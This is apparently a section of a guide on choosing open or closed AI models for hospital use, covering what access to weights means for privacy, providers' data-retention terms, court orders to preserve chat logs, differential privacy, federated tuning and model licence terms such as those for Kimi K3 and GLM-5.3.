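The table below adds accountability and separates the different kinds of code. It shows how much a missing or restricted part harms each goal. A dagger (†) marks a verdict by Agrawal and Mayer, and the other entries are inferences from the arguments in this section.

| Part that the developer withholds or restricts | Privacy | Autonomy | Diversity (federated use only) | Accountability |
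|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Severe† | Severe† | Slight† | Severe |
| **Architecture** | Severe† | Severe† | Slight† | Severe |
| **Deployment code only** | Slight | Slight | None | Slight |
| **Training code** | None | Slight | None | Slight |
| **Licence** | None† | Severe† | Slight† | Slight |
| **Training data** | None† | None† | None† | Severe |
| **System prompt and usage records of a hosted model** | None | Slight | None | Severe |

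Some of the inferred entries are debatable. Closed training code gets "slight" for autonomy because it hinders only the few users who could afford to retrain the model on other data. It gets "slight" for accountability because a good technical report can describe much of the method, and outsiders could not repeat the training without the data anyway. A licence gets "slight" for accountability because its terms may keep only some researchers from testing the model. A hidden system prompt limits autonomy a little because it can override the user's requests.

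The accountability column covers both how easily others can check a model and whether its developer can be held responsible for harm. Released weights make checking easier, but Nobel and colleagues argue that they also let the original developer distance itself from any harm once other people are running the model.

The table also leaves out the harm that openness can do, because it follows Agrawal and Mayer in covering only what users lose when a part is closed. Publishing training data that contain health records would expose the patients in them. Usage records are just as sensitive, because the logs of a hospital's summarising service could contain every note it had processed. These are the materials investigators most need, but they can also do the most damage to privacy, so it may be better to give a few auditors access than to publish them.

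### Using the table outside federated learning

Most users work alone. The privacy and autonomy columns still apply to them, because a single hospital depends on a provider just as three would. The diversity column doesn't apply, because a hospital working alone has no other participants whose data it could miss.

The case for open weights is a little weaker for some clinics. Agrawal and Mayer give little weight to the convenience of hosted models, partly because participants in federated learning need their own machines anyway. But a small clinic may have no machine that can run a large model. Released weights then protect its notes only if it buys or rents suitable machines that it controls, or settles for a smaller model. A clinic that already stores its records with a cloud company also gives up less privacy by running a model there than a clinic whose notes have never left the building.

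Some licence terms also matter less to users who don't share their models. A rule about redistribution may never affect a hospital that tunes a model for its own staff, but it would matter if the hospital wanted to share its adapter with a neighbouring clinic.

### Other lists of goals

People with different goals rank the released parts differently. The fifteen reasons for openness that Basdevant and colleagues list include audits, tools for regulators and recourse for people harmed by a decision. Privacy has no entry of its own, but they mention more private, local set-ups under avoiding dependence on one vendor. Downloading a model often serves both goals, but a restrictive licence can mean that it serves only one. A patient harmed by a decision can complain to the hospital whatever model it used, though the hospital may struggle to explain what went wrong. Basdevant and colleagues therefore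 overstate the problem when they write that closed systems offer no recourse.

Nobel and colleagues write for policymakers and consider four public goals: safety, innovation and economic growth, democratic access and control, and national security. They discuss accountability under both safety and democratic control. They treat privacy mainly as something that open data and records can damage.

The difference is clearest for weights. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Nobel and colleagues consider this the most acute safety risk of openness, because a harmful model stays available and its developer cannot stop people from using it. For a hospital it is an advantage, because nobody can take away a model its work depends on. Agrawal and Mayer consider only the participants' side, which is reasonable in a guide for people choosing a model but does not settle whether a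 developer should release one.

Because openness serves several goals, a single score for it is of little use to a buyer. Two models could get the same score, one because its weights were released and the other because its training data was, but only the first would let a hospital process its notes on its own computers. Basdevant and colleagues report that EleutherAI raised a related objection to an index that scores developers on transparency. EleutherAI warned that such scores can turn transparency into the goal, when it is a means to other things, such as accountability.

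### Systems with open and closed parts

Agrawal and Mayer analyse only single models and warn that large AI systems increasingly combine several components. A small model may draft text for a larger one, a router may select which model answers, and the system may also include safety filters, document search and outside tools. Each of these can be open or closed, whether or not the main model is open.

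Suppose the hospital runs Olmo, a fully open model, on its own server and adds a search of old notes so that Olmo can take a patient's history into account. To build the search index, it uses another company's closed model, which turns each note into a list of numbers that the search can compare. The hospital has then sent its whole archive to that company, even though it sent nothing to Olmo's developer. Basdevant and colleagues mention other components that developers add to such products, including content filters, usage logs and caches of earlier results. Each of these could also hold or transmit parts of the notes.

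Mixing open and closed components affects each goal differently. For privacy, a single outside component that reads the notes undoes the benefit of running everything else inside the hospital. Autonomy depends on how easily the hospital can replace the closed part. It could perhaps switch to an open indexing model over a weekend, but replacing the main model would mean testing all its summaries again. For accountability, the hospital needs a record of what each component did. If a summary omits an allergy, the search may have missed the relevant note, or Olmo may have received the note and failed to use it.

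The opposite mixture is also common. Nobel and colleagues describe open-source applications that rely on a closed model and therefore share its limits on transparency and user control. Reading all of such an application's code would not tell the hospital what the model's provider did with the hospital's notes.

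## Keeping data private

A single discharge note helps show who can see a hospital's data. Suppose the note names a patient with heart failure, lists her drugs and mentions an overdose ten years ago, and the hospital wants a half-page summary. The hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines, run the same model on rented machines, tune a gray-box model on a host's service, or send the note to a black-box model.

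### One note, four set-ups

When the hospital runs the model on its own machines, the note goes from the records system to a server in the building, and the summary comes back the same way. The model's developer receives nothing. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data, but the software that runs them can, so a careful hospital blocks the server's internet connection. Copies of the note may remain in logs and backups. A court could order the hospital to produce them, but the hospital would know about the order and could contest it.

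If the hospital rents a server from a cloud company and installs the weights there, it still decides what the software logs. But the cloud company owns the machine, and the note must be readable in the machine's memory for the model to process it. The hospital can protect stored copies by encrypting the disk with a key that only it holds. An administrator at the cloud company who can inspect the memory could still read the note.

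With a gray-box tuning service, the hospital first uploads a few thousand notes with their summaries, which the host stores for training, and then sends each new note to the tuned model. Agrawal and Mayer point out that the host receives and processes all this as plain text. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, because the host has to decrypt the text before the model can use it. Other companies may also handle the text. OpenAI states in its developer guide that it uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests from customers who choose American or European processing.

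A hospital may share less of its archive with a black-box service than with a gray-box one, because it doesn't send a training file. It sends the new note and any old notes it includes in the prompt as examples.

| Set-up | Who can read the note | Where copies may remain | Whom a court could order to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own machines, downloaded weights** | Hospital staff with access | The hospital's logs and backups | The hospital |
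| **Rented machines, downloaded weights** | Hospital staff and, in principle, the cloud company's administrators | Disks that the hospital controls but the cloud company owns | The hospital, and the cloud company for whatever it can read |
| **Gray-box tuning service** | The hospital, and the host and its subcontractors as far as the terms allow | The host's training files and logs, and perhaps the tuned adapter | The hospital and the host |
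| **Black-box service** | The hospital, and the provider and its subcontractors as far as the terms allow | The provider's logs and saved conversations | The hospital and the provider |

The table has no separate row for an open-weight model on a host's service, because the note goes to the host whether or not the weights are open. A hospital that sends notes to a hosted copy of Inkling gets only as much privacy as the host's terms and security provide, though it can move to a host with better terms.

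### What providers keep, and for how long

OpenAI does not train its models on data that customers send through its API unless they agree. But by default it keeps logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

Customers that OpenAI approves can get "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts and answers after processing a request. Exceptions include fine-tuning and the document indexes that customers store with OpenAI for searching. OpenAI keeps the files uploaded for fine-tuning and the tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, so a hospital with zero retention for its daily summaries could still have several thousand notes on OpenAI's servers from tuning the model.

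American hospitals also need a contract that covers health data under the federal privacy law, HIPAA. OpenAI offers one, but it excludes live web searches. A summariser that looked up an unfamiliar drug online could therefore send text from a note outside the contract's coverage.

Anthropic's data-retention terms for its strongest models changed during 2026. After launching Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it required business customers to accept 30 days' data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It did not allow zero retention in any workspace with access to these models, including on other companies' platforms such as Microsoft's Azure. Customers objected, and Anthropic changed its terms when it launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos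 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. The new scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the records needed for safety monitoring themselves or with certain cloud providers.

Anthropic still applies its policies for these models wherever customers use them, including on third-party clouds. A hospital therefore cannot avoid those policies by buying Claude through the cloud company that already stores its records. The strict rule and the softer one came three months apart, so a hospital should check the terms for the model and feature it uses, and check again when it changes either.

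Terms should also state who may read what the provider keeps. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegation is unproven and concerns the consumer product, but a hospital should ask any host whether outside companies can read the data it keeps.

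### A court order to keep deleted chats

A court can order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May Wang ordered it to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

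OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan for small businesses, and API customers without zero retention. A clinic that had been sending notes through the API on the default terms would have lost the 30-day limit on how long OpenAI kept them, without doing anything. ChatGPT Enterprise, the education plan and API customers with zero retention were exempt.

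In June, District Judge Sidney Stein declined to narrow the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of mostly news-related websites.

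The publishers then obtained some of the logs. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work, but Wang ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million chats. Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected the objection that it would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes removing or masking personal details first and limiting what the publishers could copy. Clinical notes would be hard to anonymise reliably, because a rare disease and an admission date may be enough to identify someone.

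In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding evidence, which OpenAI denies (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

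None of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep were parties to the case. A hospital with its own machines can also face a court order, but usually only in its own disputes. If it uses a host, orders made in the host's disputes can cover its data too.

### Ways to make a hosted model more private

Defenders of hosted models can reply that good contracts and technology remove most of these risks. In the New York Times case, zero retention protected the customers who had it, because OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs to preserve. It is the simplest available measure and, for many organisations, the most useful.

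Zero retention still leaves the note readable on the provider's machines during processing, and the customer has to trust the provider to delete it. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing.

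Providers want to retain data partly because some misuse shows up only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a compromise called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the records on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse and report only the type and severity of the activity to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff never see the text, even when the system flags it. For a hospital, this would be much better than 30 days of readable logs. However, the provider's software would still process the hospital's notes, and a false alarm could lead to a suspended account.

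Hardware-isolated computing, also called confidential or trusted computing, is meant to keep the host from reading data even while the model runs. The processor encrypts the part of the memory that the model uses and blocks all other software on the machine, including the host's, from reading it. Before the hospital sends a note, its computer requests the chip's signed statement of which program is inside the protected area. If the hospital or its auditor has examined that program, the hospital encrypts the note so that only that program can open it. The same method can protect notes on a rented server.

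This protection is stronger than a contract, because the host would have to defeat the hardware to read the notes. But the hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and accept that someone may find a flaw in the design. The host can still see when requests arrive and how long they are. The protected program could also leak the notes, for example by writing them to an unprotected log, so the hospital or an auditor has to be able to inspect its code.

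Computing directly on encrypted notes would keep them more private, because the host would never hold a readable copy. In *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations*, Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues (2024) considered this technique too immature for models as large as those commercial providers offer.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses a different risk, that someone could learn about an individual record from the results of training. It limits how much any one record can change those results. Let A be the procedure that tunes the model, D the hospital's set of notes, and D′ the same set with one note added or removed. For every set R of possible results, the procedure has to satisfy

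Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one note can increase the probability of a result. A smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose an attacker types in the name of the patient with heart failure to see whether the tuned model mentions an overdose. If the hospital had left her note out of the training data, the probability of that might be 1%. Ignoring δ, including her note can raise it to at most 1.1% if ε is 0.1, and to at most 2.7% if ε is 1. If ε is 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the limit is far above 100%, so the formula guarantees nothing in this example. Hanke and colleagues used an ε of 8 for most of their comparisons, in line with common practice. A model tuned at that setting may leak very little, but the guarantee is too weak to show this, so the model has to be tested.

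The value of δ also needs care. Hanke and colleagues set it to 1 divided by the number of records. With 10,000 notes, δ is 0.0001, and a procedure that published one randomly chosen note in full would still satisfy the formula. The guarantee also applies to single records, so for a patient with twelve notes in the set, the effective ε can be twelve times as large.

To achieve differential privacy, the training software usually caps each note's effect on the weights and then adds random noise. If one unusual note would move a weight by 5 and the cap is 1, it moves the weight by only 1, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the note was in the training data. The model loses some accuracy, particularly on rare conditions, because it can't learn much from any one note.

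Differential privacy does not protect the note that the hospital wants summarised, because adding noise to that note could put a wrong dose in the summary. If a host does the tuning, it also sees the original training notes before it adds any noise, so the guarantee protects patients from people who use the tuned model but not from the host.

### An experiment with open and closed models

Hanke and colleagues compared ways of adapting open and closed models to private data with differential privacy. They considered three parties: a company with private records, the provider of a closed model, and a customer who sends the company a query. Private data can leak to the provider when the company adapts the model or the customer sends a query, and to the customer through the model's answers.

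They tested four published methods for closed models, all of which adapt the model through the text of the prompt. With DP-ICL, the company divides its records into about 100 groups and puts each group into a separate prompt. The model answers every new query once per prompt, and the company combines the answers, adding some noise. PromptPATE uses a similar vote to label public examples, and the company puts the best of these into a reusable prompt. DP-FewShotGen generates artificial examples that resemble the private ones. DP-OPT writes the prompt with an open model on the company's own machines and sends only the finished prompt to the provider.

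All four methods limit what customers can learn about the private records from the answers, but all of them reveal the customers' queries to the provider. Three also reveal many of the private records to the provider, although one version of DP-FewShotGen avoids this by using a local open model. DP-OPT, the fourth method, also avoids this, but a company with a suitable open model for writing the prompts could tune that model instead and not use the provider at all.

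Hanke and colleagues tested private versions of soft prompt tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning on open models. The table shows results from four tasks in classifying short texts, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. The costs cover training and 10,000 queries on the film-review task.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Cost | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna 7B (open), private LoRA** | 90.3% | $14.58 | Nothing |
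| **RoBERTa Large (open), private LoRA** | 89.3% | $3.85 | Nothing |
| **Claude 2.1 (closed), PromptPATE** | 84.5% | $53.60 | Private records and queries |
| **GPT-3 Davinci (closed), DP-OPT** | 81.4% | $8.10 | Queries and a privately written prompt |
| **GPT-4 Turbo (closed), DP-ICL** | 68.2% | $138.00 | Private records and queries |

RoBERTa Large has only 355 million weights, about a five-hundredth of the estimated size of GPT-3 Davinci. The gap in cost was wider for summarising conversations, the task closest to the hospital's. BART-Large, a small open model, scored 39.1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary, for about $4. The best closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 33.8 for $449. GPT-4 Turbo scored 33.4 and cost $3,419, mainly because DP-ICL queries the model so many times.

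The finding about who sees the data is very solid because it follows from how the methods work, not from the particular models. The open models' advantage in accuracy is less certain. GPT-4 Turbo's low average comes largely from a score of 16.2% on sorting questions into six types, where its API returned too few of the probabilities that DP-ICL needs. On film reviews it scored 95.9%, almost the same as the best open model. Claude 2.1 beat Vicuna on two of the four tasks despite running under a stricter privacy setting. BART-Large had a head start because its developers had already tuned it to summarise news articles. Pythia 1B, an open model without that tuning, scored 34.7, only slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo.

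Hanke and colleagues estimated the costs of open models from cloud rental prices but, when assessing privacy, assumed that the models ran on the company's own machines. The lowest cost and the strongest privacy in the table therefore come from different set-ups. The costs also leave out staff and the time that a hospital's own machine stands idle.

All these models and prices are from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show how today's closed models would compare. The experiment also left out fine-tuning through a provider's API, which might have been more accurate than prompts but would still have revealed the records. The conclusion that open models are "strictly preferable" is right for privacy if the company runs them itself. For accuracy and cost, a buyer would need to run a new comparison on its own task.

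### Why local weights are not enough

A hospital that tunes a downloaded model on its patient notes can reveal some of them through the model, even if the notes never leave the building. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them, so if patients can ask the model questions, one may receive a sentence from another's record. Even a small adapter file can carry this risk, so the hospital should protect it as carefully as the notes and think hard before sharing it with another clinic.

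An attacker may be able to learn private facts about a person without extracting any text from a model. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (2023), by Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on its patients' data to predict cancer. Models tend to behave differently on data from their training, so someone who already has a person's data can test whether the model was trained on it. This is called a membership inference attack. A positive result suggests that the person was a patient at the hospital and may reveal that they had cancer. The attack is easier for someone who has the weights and can inspect the model's internal calculations, so a hospital that publishes its tuned model takes a greater risk than one that only lets people query it.

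Hospitals that tune a model together face further risks because they exchange updates in every round. Agrawal and Mayer consider three attacks: membership inference; gradient inversion, in which someone reconstructs training records from an update; and poisoning, in which a participant sends updates that make the model worse or plant a hidden behaviour in it.

The risks depend on the tuning method. Agrawal and Mayer find that full fine-tuning, LoRA and other adapters are vulnerable to all three attacks, but also let participants use the full range of defences. With prompt tuning, instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses) and RLHF, the risks depend more on whether the material contains anything sensitive. For example, a prompt that includes three real patient notes could reveal all of them, while one that only asks for short sentences reveals nothing about patients.

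Besides differential privacy, another defence is secure aggregation, which lets a server add up the hospitals' updates without seeing any of them. In the earlier example of averaging, hospitals A, B and C contributed 0.09, 0.15 and 0.36 to one weight, for a total of 0.60. Suppose they first agree on secret numbers that add up to zero, such as 0.50, −0.20 and −0.30, and each adds its own number to its contribution. The server receives 0.59, −0.05 and 0.06, which reveal little about any one hospital but still add up to 0.60. Homomorphic encryption similarly lets the server add encrypted updates without decrypting them.

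Both methods hide the separate updates but not the finished model, which may still have memorised a note, so hospitals may need differential privacy as well. They also make poisoning harder to detect. The usual defence, Byzantine-robust aggregation, reduces the influence of updates that differ greatly from the others, but a server that cannot see the updates cannot easily compare them. Three hospitals that trust one another may prefer to hide their updates from the server, while a larger group with unknown members may worry more about poisoning.

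Agrawal and Mayer note that participants have fewer attacks to defend against when the model is closed, because they control less of it. This does not make a closed model safer, because the provider has to protect the parts that the hospitals cannot reach, and the hospitals have to trust that it does. Running the weights locally is more work for the hospitals, but it lets them choose and test the defences themselves.

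### The people in the original training data

Running a model locally does not protect the privacy of people whose information is in its original training data. Developers collect much of that data from the internet, and some of it is personal. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of a model that completes the words "My social security number" with a real person's number. This can happen by accident, or because someone searches for prompts that bring out memorised text.

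The risk exists for both open and closed models, but releasing the weights increases it. An attacker who has the weights can make unlimited attempts in private and examine the model's internal calculations, while the provider of a closed model can limit requests and filter answers. Removing a web page does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and nobody can recall downloaded copies of the model. Releasing the weights helps protect the hospital's patients but can harm the privacy of people whose information is in the training data.

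The same attacks can also help the people whose data was used. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that someone could use membership inference to show that a company had trained a model on personal data or copyrighted pictures without permission. Released weights make such evidence easier to gather.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must assess each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider every means that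 people are reasonably likely to use.

A model that anyone can download is likely to face more kinds of attack than one that only a hospital's staff can use, so its developer may need stronger evidence that it is anonymous. That evidence can include how the developer selected and cleaned the training data, whether it used differential privacy, and the results of attempts to extract data from the model. A hospital that tunes a model on patient notes has to ask the same questions about its own version, even if the original was anonymous.

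The Board also considered organisations that use a model another developer trained unlawfully on personal data. If the model still contains personal data, the organisation should check appropriately how the developer obtained the data, for example by finding out whether a regulator or court has ruled against the developer. If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use, although the hospital still has to handle its patients' notes lawfully. This check is difficult when the developer publishes no information about its training data. Agrawal and Mayer are right that closed training data do not expose the hospital's notes, but they can leave a European hospital unable to show that it chose its model with proper care.

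## What the licence allows

A hospital that has a model's weights and the machines to run them still needs permission to use the model. Licences vary more in what they permit than they did a year ago. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0, while leading Chinese developers, many of whom had used the MIT or Apache licences in 2025, began writing stricter licences of their own. *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (Laurent, 2026) reports that there were at least eight major vendors of open-weight models in September 2026, and that no two licensed their models identically.

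### An order for reading a licence

Seven terms of a model's licence are worth checking: who may use the model, for what purposes, up to what size, in which countries, what the user must display, which terms apply to tuned versions, and how the permission ends.

Most licences give permission to anyone, but a licence that mentions "affiliates" can also count the business of organisations related to the licensee. The licences for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), both count the revenue of the licensee's affiliates without defining the term. Brand and Lambert point out that the Chinese text of GLM-5.3's licence uses a term that Chinese law does define, so the two versions could count different organisations as affiliates. A hospital that belongs to a chain or a university is safer assuming that the whole group's revenue counts.

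A licence may also limit the purposes a model can be used for. The M2.7 model from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is free only for non-commercial use, and commercial users need written authorisation first. In a Hugging Face discussion called *license*, someone asked whether using M2.7 to write a commercial application counts as commercial use. It is safer to ask the developer before writing the application. Some licences also refer to a separate policy on prohibited uses, and some restrict what people do with a model's outputs. A 2025 licence from MiniMax forbids using outputs to improve any other large language model. Under that rule, a hospital could not have the model write sample summaries and then train a smaller model on them.

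A licence's size limit may apply to users or revenue, for one product or a whole corporate group, over a month or a year. Licences also differ in when the limit is checked. Under Meta's Llama 3 licence, the limit applies to monthly users at the model's release, so a company that passes 700 million users later does not have to ask Meta for permission. Kimi K3's limit applies to revenue over any 12 consecutive months, so a growing company has to keep checking.

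Few licences limit where people may use a model, but those that do can exclude whole countries. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to hosted models, reports that the licence for the downloadable weights of MiniMax's H3 model excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and that the exclusion also covers the model's outputs. MiniMax still offers H3 worldwide through its API. Atlas Cloud has an interest in publicising the restriction, but it cites the clauses. If this reading is right, an American company could use H3 only by sending its data to a host, even though the weights are on the internet.

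Developers can easily miss a licence's display rules, although the rules are simple to follow. Llama 3's licence requires products that use the model to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and the name of any model tuned from Llama 3 must begin with "Llama 3".

Licences also differ in whether and how they can end. Apache 2.0 gives a permanent copyright licence, but its patent licence ends for anyone who sues over patents in the licensed work. Meta can end a Llama licence if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. The MIT and Kimi K3 licences have no termination clause. A new version's licence does not normally affect copies of earlier versions, so GLM-5.2 is still available under MIT terms although GLM-5.3 is not. Developers can replace the licence file in a repository at any time, so it is safer to save a copy with the weights.

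### Eight licences compared

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material, as long as copies keep its short notice. Apache 2.0 adds an express patent licence and requires people who pass on modified files to mark the changes. Both were written for software. In 2025 the Linux Foundation published OpenMDW, a similarly permissive licence for models. Its first version covers the weights, architecture, data, documentation and code together, and gives permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law. That breadth is useful because lawyers disagree about which of these rights apply to weights. OpenMDW places no conditions on outputs. Anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses the licence, unless they were sued first.

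| Licence | Who needs further permission | What users must display or pass on |
|---|---|---|
| **MIT** | Nobody | The notice, with every copy |
| **Apache 2.0** | Nobody | The licence, existing notices and a note of changed files, with every copy |
| **OpenMDW 1.0** | Nobody | The licence and notices, with every copy |
| **Llama 3** | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model | "Built with Meta Llama 3" |
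| **Kimi K3** | Groups that run a model-hosting business and have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | "Kimi K3", in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| **Qwen3.8-Max** | Model hosts and makers of AI work assistants, above $50 million a year | The model's name, at the same sizes as for Kimi K3 |
| **MiniMax M3** | Commercial users above $20 million a year | "Built with MiniMax M3", in commercial use |
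| **GLM-5.3** | Groups that run a model-hosting business and have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months | The notice, with every copy |

Alibaba's Qwen models have different licences. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the Max licence as similar to MIT, with a display rule and a separate licence for larger hosts and coding assistants. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* uses the wider term "AI work assistants", which the licence for a sibling model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, defines as products designed mainly for coding or office work. Under the Flash-Next licence, hosts and makers of work assistants need a separate licence for commercial use whatever their revenue, because the only revenue threshold is in the display rule. A two-person company would therefore need Alibaba's permission to sell a coding assistant built on Flash-Next,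 but not one built on the much larger Max. It would never need permission to sell one built on Qwen3.8-27B, which has an Apache 2.0 licence.

Sources describe MiniMax M3's revenue threshold differently. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that commercial users with less than $20 million in annual revenue only have to send MiniMax a one-time notice. systems-analysis.ru describes the threshold as applying to products that earn more than that amount. A hospital with $300 million in revenue and a small paid summarising service would exceed the threshold under the first description but not the second. Brand and Lambert add that M3's licence prohibits certain uses.

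The extra condition in GLM-5.3's licence is a security review, whose scope and method Z.ai "reasonably" determines. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, concludes that the licence works like MIT for any company of normal size. That is right for a company that runs the model itself, but a hospital that wants to use GLM-5.3 through one of the largest cloud providers depends on whether that provider has passed the review. The hospital could avoid this by renting a server and installing the weights itself, or by using the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a plain MIT licence.

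### The Kimi K3 licence in practice

Willison (2026), in *13 posts tagged “kimi”*, records that Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had an MIT licence with one addition, the display rule for very large products. A year later, K3 kept that rule and added the requirement for hosts. Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". Because its licence limits use, K3 is classed as Weights Available AI in the G7's scheme.

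A company needs an agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose if it or any affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The licence defines Model as a Service as giving outsiders access to a language model, for running or tuning it, with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data, such as by selling API access. The definition excludes products in which the model only powers particular features, and services that only relay requests to models on someone else's machines.

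This rule and the display rule don't apply to internal use, which the licence defines as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. They also don't apply to anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or through a "certified inference partner", a host that Moonshot has approved.

An insurer with $900 million in annual revenue could use K3 to sort claims for its own staff without an agreement and without having to display anything, because the use is internal. This would be true even if a sister company sold API access to models.

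If the insurer sends clients letters written by K3, the outputs reach third parties and the exemption no longer applies. The insurer still needs no agreement unless it or an affiliate runs a Model as a Service business. The display rule depends on the revenue of the product or service that uses K3, not on the insurer's total revenue of $75 million a month. If the insurance line that sends the letters earns more than $20 million a month, its user interface must prominently display "Kimi K3". The licence has no alternative rule for paper letters, which have no user interface.

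A start-up with $19 million in revenue over the past 12 months can sell API access to K3 without an agreement. If it earned $1.1 million last January and earns $2.2 million this January, its 12-month total rises to $20.1 million and it needs an agreement. If a larger company buys the start-up, the buyer's revenue could put it over the threshold immediately.

The terms are harshest for a company with $50 million in revenue that sells API access to a different model and wants to use K3 for one feature of a product. The feature would not count as Model as a Service, but the company already runs a Model as a Service business, so it needs an agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The threshold applies to the whole group's revenue, so the company would need the agreement even if API sales brought in $1 million of the $50 million and K3 earned nothing.

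If that company's API only relays requests to another company's machines, it doesn't run a Model as a Service business under the definition. Otherwise it can use K3 through a certified partner, but the partner processes the company's data and may add terms. The terms for Kimi models at Databricks, a cloud data company, forbid customers from using the models or their outputs to build anything that competes with them. K3's own licence has no such rule.

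A hospital with $300 million in annual revenue could use K3 for its doctors' summaries without an agreement. Putting those summaries on a website for patients would make the outputs available to third parties, so the display rule might apply. The licence does not specify whether the "service" is the hospital, which earns $25 million a month, or the website, which earns nothing. If the hospital let neighbouring clinics send their own prompts to its copy of K3, it might be running a Model as a Service business, at least if it charged them. Giving the clinics only a "summarise" button inside a records program would be safer, because the definition excludes embedded features.

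K3's licence also leaves open three questions known since K2. Duan (2025) raised them on an Open Source Initiative mailing list, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*: whether a product "uses" Kimi if Kimi only cleaned the data for training another model, what counts as a derivative work, and how to count monthly users when licensees can sublicense the model.

K3's terms may not apply to its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in early November 2026. The repository, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a separate licence called "kimi-k3.1-pro". The new name does not prove that the thresholds changed. Moonshot's K2.5 licence repeated the K2 clause with only the model's name altered, while its K3 licence added a much stricter one. A buyer needs to compare the K3 and K3.1 Pro licences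 before relying on any of the cases above.

### What a tuned model inherits

Fine-tuning a model does not remove its original licence. Anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version of an MIT-licensed model must include the MIT notice, and K3's rules for hosts and large products expressly cover derivative works. A developer who fine-tunes K3 therefore cannot free later users from those rules by publishing the new version under Apache 2.0.

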